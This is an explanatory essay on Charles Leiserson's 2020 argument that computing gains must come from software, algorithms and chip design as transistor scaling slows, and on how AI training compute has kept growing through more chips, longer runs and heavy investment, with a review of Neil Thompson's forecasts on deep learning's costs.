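# Charles Leiserson's post-Moore thesis and the growth of AI compute

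## What Leiserson and his co-authors argued in 2020

Charles Leiserson is a computer science professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who works on making programs run faster. He also co-wrote an algorithms textbook that has sold about a million copies.

In June 2020 Leiserson and six co-authors published *There's plenty of room at the Top* in the journal *Science*. For half a century computers had become faster mainly because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up processors, but transistors could not shrink much further. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argued that further gains would have to come from better software, better algorithms and more streamlined chips. This matters for artificial intelligence because training AI models takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Since 2020 the amount used to train the leading models has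 grown about fourfold a year, much faster than the number of transistors on a chip.

### Moore's law and the end of rising clock speeds

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed the period to two years, and that version became known as Moore's law. It is an observation about manufacturing, specifically about the number of transistors on a chip, not their speed. For decades, though, processors also got faster. As transistors shrank, each one switched faster and used less power, so a square millimetre of chip gave off about as much heat as before, and manufacturers could keep raising the clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Chen (2025), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on fast software, compared Apple computers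 that sold at similar prices. The Apple II of 1977 ran at 1 megahertz and the Power Macintosh G5 of 2004 at 1.8 gigahertz, 1,800 times the rate.

Then clock speeds stopped rising. Gropp, in *Using Performance Engineering to Navigate the Revolution in Computing*, dates the change to 2005–2006, when current leaking through the smaller transistors became a serious problem. Almost twenty years later, clock speeds were still close to where they had stalled, at 2.5–3.5 gigahertz. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them for extra cores, which are separate processors on the same chip. A program that carries out its steps one after another gains nothing from a second core. Well before 2020, programmers had therefore lost some of the speedup that new chips once gave their programs without extra work.

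Moore's law itself also slowed. Chen's example is Intel, which reached its "14 nanometre" generation of chips in 2014 but took until 2019 to reach the next one, "10 nanometre", a step that had historically taken two years. Shrinking also has a physical limit, since the repeating unit of a silicon crystal is about half a nanometre across. But Intel is one manufacturer, and Gropp, who agrees that the law is slowing, notes that chips are still becoming denser. It seems fairest to read the 2020 article as claiming that progress is slowing, without a particular date on which it stops.

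Leiserson and colleagues divided computing into two parts. The Bottom is semiconductor physics and silicon fabrication, which produce smaller transistors. The Top is software, algorithms and hardware architecture (how designers arrange the available transistors). Conte (2020) explained in *SCIENCE Article on Driving Computer Performance After Moore’s Law* that the names play on "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Conte was writing for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes long-range computing research. He endorsed the article without reservation and noted that the consortium had held its own workshop on specialized chips two years earlier.

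The Top includes chip design. A new AI processor can therefore benefit from both the Bottom, by having more transistors, and the Top, by using them better. Anyone testing the argument has to separate these two gains.

### Performance engineering

Performance engineering means rewriting software so that it does the same job faster on the same hardware. The authors demonstrated it by multiplying two matrices, square tables of numbers with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. To find one entry of the result, a computer takes a row of one matrix and a column of the other, multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the products. That makes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions for every entry, and there are 4,096 × 4,096 entries:

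2 × 4,096³ = 2³⁷ ≈ 137 billion operations

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP a computer performs each second. A job's size is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed on a particular program is measured in FLOP/s.

The authors began with the few lines that most programmers would write first, in Python, which is popular for its ease of use. The program took about seven hours. Python runs through an interpreter, which has to decode each instruction before carrying it out, and does so again on every pass through a loop. The same method in C, which a compiler translates into machine code beforehand, ran 47 times as fast, in about nine minutes.

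The next gains came from using hardware that the C program had left idle. Splitting the loops among the machine's 18 cores sped up the program by a factor of about 7. Reorganizing the calculation into small blocks added a factor of about 20. Each block could fit in the processor's cache, a small memory that holds recently used numbers, so the processor seldom had to wait for data from the much slower main memory. Vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, added a final factor of about 9. The finished program took 0.41 seconds and ran 62,806 times as fast as the original. It performed the same 137 billion FLOP, but at about 335 billion FLOP/s instead of 5 million.

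MIT's lecturers teach a similar test with different steps and timings, so its numbers and the article's are not interchangeable. Schardl (2023), one of the article's co-authors, tabulated the lecture version in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*. In that version, Python takes just under six hours, C is 18 times as fast, and the best hand-tuned program is 53,292 times as fast. Intel's ready-made mathematics library is 51,497 times as fast, so a programmer who called it would have had nearly the whole gain without any tuning.

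Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication, which AI developers already run through tuned libraries. The factor of 62,806 is a speedup over slow, ordinary code, so it does not indicate how much faster they could still make a training program.

A second example concerns what the authors called software bloat. Programmers often solve a new problem by adapting a program that solves an old one, a shortcut that the authors called reduction. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, the announcement from Leiserson's own laboratory, has the case of a system that must recognize only the spoken words "yes" and "no". A programmer in a hurry takes a program that recognizes a large vocabulary and restricts its answers. One such shortcut costs little, but they stack. If each layer runs at 80% of the speed of a purpose-built solution,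 then twenty layers leave

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2% of the possible speed. The program is then some 87 times slower than it could be, which MIT CSAIL rounded to 100. These are illustrative numbers, and the answer is very sensitive to them: at 90% a layer, twenty layers would leave 12%.

### Algorithms and streamlined hardware

A better algorithm needs fewer operations, whereas the matrix programmers performed the same operations faster. Leiserson and his co-authors' main example was the maximum-flow problem, which asks how much traffic a network can carry from one point to another when every link has a limited capacity. Since the late 1970s, better algorithms had cut the time to solve it by nearly as much as better hardware had. Algorithms improve in jumps, which eventually get smaller on a well-studied problem. The co-authors therefore expected the most progress on newer problems, including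 machine learning. They also wanted theorists to replace their simplified model of a computer with one closer to real, parallel hardware.

In *Paper notes*, a blog series on sustainable computing, Mytton doubted how far this applies outside universities. He asked how many published algorithms ever reach the programs that most programmers write. His doubt seems reasonable for business software, but it has less force in AI, where the same company often employs both the people who devise a new training method and the people who run it.

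Streamlining hardware means doing a job with fewer transistors. A designer can replace one complicated core with several simple ones, which helps if the work can be split into pieces that run in parallel. Or the designer can build a chip for one kind of work and leave out everything that work does not need. The graphics processing unit (GPU) is the familiar example. It began as a chip for drawing images and became the standard processor for AI. Schardl told MIT CSAIL that such customized hardware could run applications "tens to hundreds of times faster".

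Leiserson and his co-authors also mentioned changing the number format, a form of specialization that suits AI particularly well. The format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. Scientific programs commonly use 64 bits, but neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, and 16 bits are often enough to train one. Circuits for shorter numbers take up less space and use less power, so a designer can fit more of them on a chip and get more operations per second from the same transistor technology.

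### Why gains at the Top come unevenly

Smaller transistors regularly made almost every program faster, with no effort from the programmer. Leiserson and colleagues expected gains at the Top to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" because each applies only to a particular program, problem or chip. Someone has to notice each opportunity, and speeding up matrix multiplication doesn't make a database faster.

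Schardl's later measurements show how hard it can be to predict the gains from this work. He moved the lecture's matrix routine from its original server to a newer one with more than five times the peak speed. With the compiler's automatic vector instructions, the routine took 0.70 seconds on the old machine and, at best, 0.82 seconds on the new one. The time fell to 0.052 seconds only after he rewrote the core of the program by hand. He then tried a variant that fetched data from the nearest cache half as often, but it took 0.063 seconds because the extra shuffling of numbers competed with the arithmetic for the same circuits. MIT CSAIL warned that an organization may not learn what a speed-up is worth until it has already paid the engineers.

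The same figures imply diminishing returns. The best hand-tuned program in the lecture ran at about 42% of the original server's theoretical peak, so rewriting the same calculation for that machine could speed it up by at most another factor of 2.4.

Leiserson and his co-authors proposed addressing these difficulties within what they called big system components, typically reusable software of more than a million lines or hardware of similar complexity. Engineers normally divide a system into modules so that one team can change its part without disturbing the others, but many of the best speed-ups cut across those divisions. A company that controls the whole component can redraw them. It can also accept a costly change in one place because it gets the benefit elsewhere. Neil Thompson, the article's second author, also observed in the MIT CSAIL announcement that Google and Amazon run such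 large data centres that even small improvements in software bring large financial returns.

A frontier AI lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, fits this description better in most respects than the companies Leiserson and his co-authors had in mind. A single training program can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, so an efficiency gain of a few per cent saves enough money to pay for a team of engineers. The lab also chooses the model's design, the training method and the number format together, so it can adjust each to suit the others. It fits less well on hardware, because although Google designs AI chips as well as models, most labs have relied heavily on Nvidia processors and can influence their design only as customers. A lab's research code also changes quickly, and each change wastes some of the earlier tuning.

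### What the authors said about AI

The 2020 article discusses machine learning only as an example, both of a young field where new algorithms should improve performance and of a use for which chips can work with less precise numbers. Leiserson and his co-authors did not forecast how much computing AI developers would use or when growth would slow. Leiserson was more direct in the MIT CSAIL announcement, where he said that further advances in machine learning, robotics and virtual reality would need "huge amounts of computational power that miniaturization can no longer provide".

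Leiserson returned to the subject a few years later in a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, the laboratory's programme for industry. He said computing capacity would still improve, but not at the relentless pace of Moore's law, and people could not rely on having more of it for new uses. He called AI a huge opportunity for performance engineering. He also worried about carbon emissions. A company that could raise its sales by 1% with a large training run would do so, he said, because everyone else would share the harm to the atmosphere, and he thought rivalry between countries made this worse. He gave no figure for the growth of AI computing.

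In that interview, Leiserson compared computing to petrol, saying that people drive more when the price falls. This complicates the thesis, because if engineers make AI training cheaper, developers may train larger models, and gains at the Top would then increase demand for chips. Mytton had noticed a related gap in the article, which is mostly about getting more from a given amount of hardware. Cloud companies rent out machines by the hour, so a customer with a heavy calculation can rent many at once without changing the code. A buyer with enough money can increase computing power by buying more hardware, even if transistors do not get smaller.

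A simple identity shows where each of these possibilities enters. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × training time in seconds

Performance engineering raises utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. Smaller transistors and better chip design raise the peak speed. The number of chips depends mainly on the budget.

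If Leiserson and his co-authors were right about the Bottom, the peak speed of each chip should grow more slowly than it used to, or its growth should come increasingly from specialization and shorter number formats. Scale should then become more expensive. Suppose a lab wants to quadruple its training compute in a year at constant utilization. If chips improve 1.4-fold a year, which means doubling about every two years, the lab needs 2.8 times as many chips, or the equivalent in longer runs. If chips improve only 1.2-fold, it needs 3.3 times as many. Training compute could still keep growing as long as someone is willing to pay for it. A growing share of AI's progress should also come from the Top. This is harder to check, because a count of FLOP doesn't capture better training methods, which let a model reach the same level of performance with less training compute.

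## Whether slower transistor scaling limits training compute

### How far transistor scaling has slowed

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors for most leading AI systems, including Nvidia's, so its record is a good guide to progress at the Bottom. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* dates the start of mass production to the end of 2022 for N3, TSMC's "3 nanometre" process, and to the second half of 2025 for N2. The next full generation, A14, should follow in 2028. The interval between generations has grown from two years to about three.

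Each new manufacturing generation, or node, also brings a smaller gain in density. Moore's law implied roughly twice as many transistors in the same area with every generation. TSMC's N2 chips are only a little over 15% denser than N3's, though the company credits N2 with "a full node benefit". For A14, TSMC expects logic, the circuits that do the calculating, to be more than 20% denser than in N2, while TrendForce (2026) put the gain at nearly 20%. Together the two steps raise density by a factor of about 1.4 in roughly six years, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it eightfold. The next process, A13, shrinks a design by a further 6%, according to TSMC (2026). TrendForce reported that C.C. Wei, the company's chief executive, said in July 2026 that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years.

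The static random-access memory (SRAM) that processors use for their caches has almost stopped shrinking. In TSMC's N5 process, the generation before N3, an SRAM cell, the circuit that stores one bit, took up 0.021 square micrometres. WikiChip's *IEDM 2022* reported that the original version of N3 cut this by 5% and the more widely used N3E did not cut it at all. Over the same step, logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense, according to Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC*. Tom's Hardware expected the cell to shrink to 0.0175 square micrometres in N2, but the N2 memory that TSMC presented in 2025 still had cells of 0.021. Engineers did fit about 10% more memory into each square millimetre by trimming the circuits around the cells, as Lapedus explained in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, but they probably cannot repeat that many times.

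This holds back the whole chip. TSMC's density figures assume a mixture of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. If logic becomes 1.6 times as dense and the other half of the chip does not shrink, the same design needs

0.5 / 1.6 + 0.5 ≈ 0.81

of its former area, so the chip as a whole is only 1.23 times as dense. AI processors use a great deal of SRAM, which makes the problem worse for them than for most chips.

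Leiserson and his co-authors were right about transistor density, and the slowdown has become clearer since they wrote. But new processes still save power. At the same speed, N2 uses 30% less power than N3, and A14 should use 25–30% less than N2. For a data centre that is short of electricity, that saving may be worth more than the extra transistors.

### What has made training compute grow

The slowdown in transistor scaling is not visible in total training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, released in May 2020, and that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 1,600 times as much, or an average increase of 4.2 times a year. Doubling every two years would have multiplied compute by about six over the same period.

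Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, training time and utilization, so its annual growth factor is the product of theirs. Epoch AI estimated each factor's growth separately for the models that ranked in the top ten by training compute, starting in 2018. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity over time, then repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the estimates varied.

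| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Doublings per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 0.76 | 41% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 0.50 | 27% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 0.61 | 33% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the growth factors multiply. The number of chips grows by a factor of 1.69 a year, which is about 0.76 doublings (log₂ 1.69), and the three factors together make 1.87 doublings a year. More chips account for 0.76 / 1.87, or about 41%, of the growth. Faster chips account for about 27%, the smallest share of the three.

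The factors multiply to about 3.6, somewhat below the 4.17-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly. Some models were missing data on one or more factors. Among models with all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is not significantly different from 4.17. The researchers left out utilization because they had it for only 22 models, in which it rose about 1.1-fold a year. Each factor's share of the growth also depends on the data used. Among the top five models, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth, and in data that begin in 2017, the speed per chip grew 1.6-fold a year. The leading labs have disclosed little since early 2025, so these figures describe the period since then less well.

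Growth of 1.41 times a year happens to match the pace of Moore's law. Speed per chip kept that pace even as transistor density fell behind, because designers also made chips larger, specialized their circuits and used shorter number formats.

### A world without faster chips

Suppose that chips had stopped getting faster and everything else had gone on as before. The product of the factors would fall from about 3.6 to 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.6 a year. After four years a lab would have

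(1 / 1.41)⁴ ≈ 0.25

or a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. It would need about 17 more months to catch up. A slowdown is closer to the 2020 argument than a complete stop, and it costs less: if chips had improved 1.2-fold a year, the lab would have about half.

These calculations assume that the number of chips would have grown as it did historically, but that number depends on what computing costs. If chips had stopped improving, the price and power of each operation would have stopped falling too. To make up the lost speed, a lab would have needed 1.69 × 1.41 ≈ 2.4 times as many chips every year. After four years it would have needed 32 times as many chips instead of 8 times as many, and its electricity bill would have risen in proportion. Most labs could not have paid for that or found the power, and customers would have bought less of a service whose cost wasn't falling.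 Newer chips cost more apiece, so a lab that stayed with an old model could have bought more chips for the same money. That would have partly offset these effects, but the simple calculation probably still understates the loss.

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the computing speed bought per dollar, rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the total peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It also multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits gains nothing on this measure.

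Hardly any of the rise came before mid-2024. Until then price-performance grew about 6% a year, partly because Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, got slightly cheaper. Someone measuring the trend at that point could reasonably have concluded that it had stalled. Then buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, and price-performance roughly doubled in a year. Blackwell's GB200 offered about 1.75 times as much speed per dollar as an H100, and its GB300 about 2.3 times. Smaller transistors explain little of the jump, since TSMC makes both generations on closely related processes.

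These are peak speeds from specification sheets that real training runs do not reach. The figures behind the average also differ widely between suppliers. Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much peak speed per dollar as an H100, but Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit.

### More chips, more money and more power

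Growth in AI compute has come more from making more chips than from making better ones. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further during 2026, but the evidence is weak, and Nvidia had only just begun to ship its next generation of chips.

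The labs' spending has risen even faster. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending was growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

Individual data centres have grown at a similar pace. In September 2024 the largest, xAI's Colossus 1 in Tennessee, had the computing power of 100,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, which Epoch AI had projected would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which used data up to early 2025, found a doubling every nine months, driven by both more chips and better ones.

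Comparing the growth of computing with the growth of electricity use separates those two causes. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months. In 70 months at these rates, computing would double ten times and power seven times, so about 70% of the growth comes from building bigger sites and 30% from more computing per watt. OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Its data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. That is about threefold a year, while their computing power grew about fourfold a year. These totals include research and running finished models as well as training, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's finding that faster chips contributed a little over a quarter of the growth in training compute.

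### How long the growth can last

Training time has the clearest limit. A lab that starts a run early gets more months of computing but has to use older chips and older methods. Suppose it must finish by a fixed date, runs for L years, and keeps the hardware and methods it started with. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI takes algorithmic efficiency to be improving threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so

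g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40 per year, and 1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Allowing for uncertainty in the trends gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible. Slower hardware progress would relax this limit slightly. With no gain in price-performance, g would be ln 3 and the best length would be about 11 months.

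Once training runs stop getting longer, about a third of the historical growth in training compute disappears. To keep compute growing 4.17-fold a year with chips improving 1.41-fold, a lab would need to use about three times as many chips each year, compared with 1.69 times as many in the past. It could do this by building larger clusters or by spreading one run over several sites.

Labs can expand their computing faster than the industry for a while, because they do not yet use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and they quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry does.

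The industry's growth depends on more than transistors. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited AI chip production in 2025, not the processors themselves. Manufacturers stack this memory in layers and mount it beside the processor, and the packaging joins the two. Factories can expand to relieve such shortages, but that takes time and money.

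Electricity supply has kept up so far, though plans for the largest sites imply slower growth. The biggest project in Epoch AI's June 2026 data was Meta's Hyperion, planned to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would be a doubling about every ten months instead of every seven, though developers may still announce a larger site. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 also implies a modest slowdown. Reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growth of about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025.

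Whether money will limit growth is harder to judge. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If the leading labs come to use most of the world's chips, spending will have to more than double every year for their computing to grow fourfold annually, even with better chips. Even just doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

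So far, lenders have been willing to finance the growth of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that funds an expansion Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has guaranteed part of the repayment on $30 billion of the chip debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

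The Bank of England was more worried in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that November. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. Borrowing costs had also risen around the world. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the Bank expected the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reported that their potential exposure was just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees.

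The two assessments are compatible. Epoch AI asked whether investors would lend, and in early 2026 they did. The Bank asked what could follow if AI earnings disappoint, and did not predict that lending would stop. Anthropic's deal illustrates the Bank's concern because a supplier has guaranteed the debt that pays for its own product.

Slower hardware progress would matter most if lending dried up and spending stopped growing. Labs could still add chips every year, but the capacity they added each year would grow only as fast as price-performance. That growth would be 49% a year at the average pace of 2023 to 2025, or 6% at the pace seen until mid-2024.

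## Forecasts built on slowing hardware, and how they turned out

Neil Thompson, who leads the MIT FutureTech research group, was the second author of the *Science* article. In July 2020, a month after it came out, he and three co-authors warned in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would soon need an unaffordable amount of computing. The paper cites the *Science* article for data on how fast processors have improved and for the point that specialized chips bring diminishing returns, as does its 2022 revision.

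Other forecasts share only one premise with the *Science* article, that hardware gains are slowing. Neither Thompson's 2021 magazine article nor Epoch AI's forecast of how fast GPUs can become mentions it. Leiserson and his co-authors made none of these forecasts in 2020, so an error in one is not necessarily theirs.

### The computational limits of deep learning

Thompson and his co-authors began with a theoretical minimum. A statistical model's error falls at best in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so performing k times better takes at least k² times as much data. Large neural networks also have more parameters, or adjustable numbers, than training examples, so the parameters have to multiply along with the data. Training cost depends on the product of the two and therefore grows at least as

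k² × k² = k⁴

On this reckoning, halving the error takes at least 16 times as much computing.

For evidence of what happened in practice, "The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" drew on 1,058 papers about image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and the recognition of names in text. Few of them reported how much computing they used, so the main result rests on 51 models tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a model must sort into 1,000 categories. Among these models, computing grew as about the ninth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error rate. Halving the error therefore took 2⁹, or about 500, times as much computing. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent was wide, from 7 to 13.9, and computing explained 43% of the variation in performance.

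The best model of the time mislabelled 11.5% of the photographs. Using the more optimistic of two curves, Thompson and colleagues projected that cutting that error rate to 5% would take 100,000 times as much computing and cost about $100 billion. The other curve assumed that the computing required grows exponentially with performance. It fitted the data nearly as well and gave a cost of $10¹⁹, far more than the world economy produces in a year.

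The factor of 100,000 does not follow from the ninth power. Going from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, and

2.3⁹ ≈ 1,800, whereas 2.3¹⁴ ≈ 116,000

The ninth power applies to the arithmetic in a single pass through the network. To estimate the computation used in all of training, the authors multiplied the number of processors by their speed and running time. This gave an exponent of about 14, which matches the projection, but they had the necessary data for only 13 models.

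The forecast reached a wider audience through the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) reported the ninth-power scaling and the $100 billion cost, but not the higher exponent that connects them. They also projected that the best error rate would reach 5% by 2025 if recent gains continued. They did not expect anyone to pay for this, and wrote that either researchers would find more efficient methods or progress would languish.

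They thought better chips would not solve the problem, because chips had contributed so little already. NASNet-A, a 2018 model, made half as many errors as AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the deep learning boom, but used more than 1,000 times as much computing. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase, and the rest came from using more processors or running them longer.

Thompson and colleagues revised the paper in 2022 with more data:

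| | First version, 2020 | Revision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers collected | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| ImageNet models in the main estimate | 51 | 80 |
| Power of performance at which computing grows | 9 | 12.5 |
| Extra computing to halve the error | about 500× | over 5,000× |
| Best error at the time | 11.5% | 9% |
| Extra computing to reach 5% | 100,000× | 567× |
| Cost of reaching 5% | $100 billion | $1 billion |

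The main estimate had become more pessimistic, yet the projected cost of reaching 5% had fallen by a factor of 100. The projection again matched the hardware-based estimate, which now covered 104 models and had an exponent of 10.8 instead of 14. The record error had also fallen from 11.5% to 9%, which at the old exponent would by itself have reduced the remaining factor from 116,000 to about 3,700. The new exponent reduced it to 567. A projection that changes this much in two years is a poor guide to what a particular result will cost, even if the general warning is sound.

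### What happened to the projections

The 2025 projection for ImageNet was never properly tested. The record error rate was 9% in 2022, and developers were by then putting most of their effort into language models. The two versions of the paper allow a rough check on the years in between. Both estimate that the record at the time took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, although the error rate had fallen from 11.5% to 9% between them. According to the 2020 estimate, that improvement should have taken about 30 times as much computing. These are rounded values from fitted curves, so they do not show that the improvement required no extra computing, but better methods probably account for a good part of it.

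The revision left out models that generate text, because its authors wanted benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers. That excluded the field where developers later spent the most. In 2021 Thompson and colleagues had cited GPT-3 as a sign that costs were becoming a problem. The model cost more than $4 million to train, and when OpenAI's researchers found a mistake in their work, they left it in because retraining was too expensive. Five years later, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter.

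The $100 billion image classifier would have needed 10²⁸ FLOP, about 20 times what xAI used to train Grok 4. If price-performance has improved 1.35-fold a year since 2020, the same training run would cost about $17 billion in 2026. A leading lab could conceivably raise that much, but not to train an image classifier.

Thompson and his co-authors were right that labs would use more processors and run them for longer, at great expense. But they expected the expense to force labs either to become more efficient or to progress more slowly. For language models, investors instead paid for much larger training runs, and efficiency improved as well. Gabriel Manso, one of the four co-authors, again used ImageNet to explain the limits of deep learning in a talk summarized by the Computing Community Consortium (2024).

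### The dispute over method

In the month the first version appeared, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, complained that it ignored a whole literature of controlled experiments in favour of "grabbing random datapoints". The criticism came in *Preprint: The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum. In such experiments, researchers keep a model's design fixed and vary only its size, data or computing, so they can tell what the computing contributes. Published models differ in many other ways. A later model usually has more computing, but also newer techniques and perhaps a more experienced team.

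The complaint about missing citations was correct. The first version cites none of the main scaling experiments, including the 2020 study of language models by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. When a later commenter pointed out that the paper did discuss such work, Branwen replied that only the version posted two years after the first did so.

In that version Thompson and colleagues defended their approach by arguing that a controlled experiment covers only the designs the experimenters choose to test, whereas a survey of published models also captures what the rest of the field invents. They also warned against forecasting how a good model would improve with more computing from how it gets worse with less. For example, a model that became useless after losing a single operation would seem to gain enormously from a tiny amount of computing, but that would not show that adding more would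 help.

Their best real example is the NASNet family, in which computing grew only as the 5.3rd power of performance. If that had continued, a NASNet with as much computing as one of the largest vision models would have had an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the actual record, but no such model appeared. EfficientNet, a family that stayed close to the record at most sizes, had an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the field's 12.2 on a comparable measure.

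This is a good reason not to extrapolate from one family of image models, but Branwen's objection remains, because a survey still cannot cleanly separate the effects of computing from those of everything that improved alongside it. When Thompson and his co-authors added the year to their calculation as a stand-in for better methods, the exponent rose from about 12 to 15.5. Some of the improvement attributed to computing in the simpler calculation therefore seems to have come from better methods. Branwen was not impressed by the new material but acknowledged that the authors now engaged with earlier research.

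### Cheap models catching up

By 2025 Thompson's group had drawn a different conclusion from diminishing returns. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that developers could keep increasing their computing but would gain less and less advantage over "meek" models, those with small budgets.

They compared a leading developer, whose spending rises every year, with someone who always spends $1,000. Their measure is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With C for training compute in FLOP, they took it to be

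loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part that no amount of computing removes. Halving the rest takes nearly 90 times as much compute. Both developers benefit from better chips, which they assumed to improve 1.4-fold a year, and from better algorithms, at 2.8-fold. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year. At first this extra money opens a gap between the two. But both losses approach 1.7, so the gap must eventually close again. With h, a and i for the annual growth from hardware, algorithms and investment, the gap is widest after

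ln[ln(h × a × i) / ln(h × a)] / (0.155 × ln i) ≈ 3.3 years

The starting point is when the small budget was enough to train a leading model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for perhaps $25,000 to $50,000, so the leaders' advantage over someone with that budget should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the peak comes about ten years after the start.

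The hardware assumption is an ordinary Moore's law trend, but the result depends mostly on algorithms and diminishing returns. If chip improvements at the Bottom stopped completely and the other factors stayed the same, the formula would put the peak at 4.1 years instead of 3.3, and the argument would still hold.

A small difference in loss may not mean a small difference in ability. When Gundlach and colleagues converted loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, they again found that the gap opened and then closed. But if a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader keeps its advantage for longer, because small differences in reliability multiply. The researchers also accepted that their reasoning might not hold for models that learn from their own attempts or from data made by other models, since such models are not simply getting closer to a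 fixed body of human text.

Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (pieces of text), the best had moved much closer to the overall leader on a harder version of the exam. When they compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. The first comparison uses the price customers pay to run a model, which can be low even if developing it took a large budget. A lab can spend heavily on a large model and then use its answers to train a small, cheap one that would not exist without that spending.

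*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument to inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer questions. Exam scores cannot exceed 100%, so models that trail the leader must eventually catch up on them, however fast the leader improves. The same may happen on measures without an upper limit, such as the time horizon used by the evaluator METR, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Using more inference compute on each task has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on that measure too.

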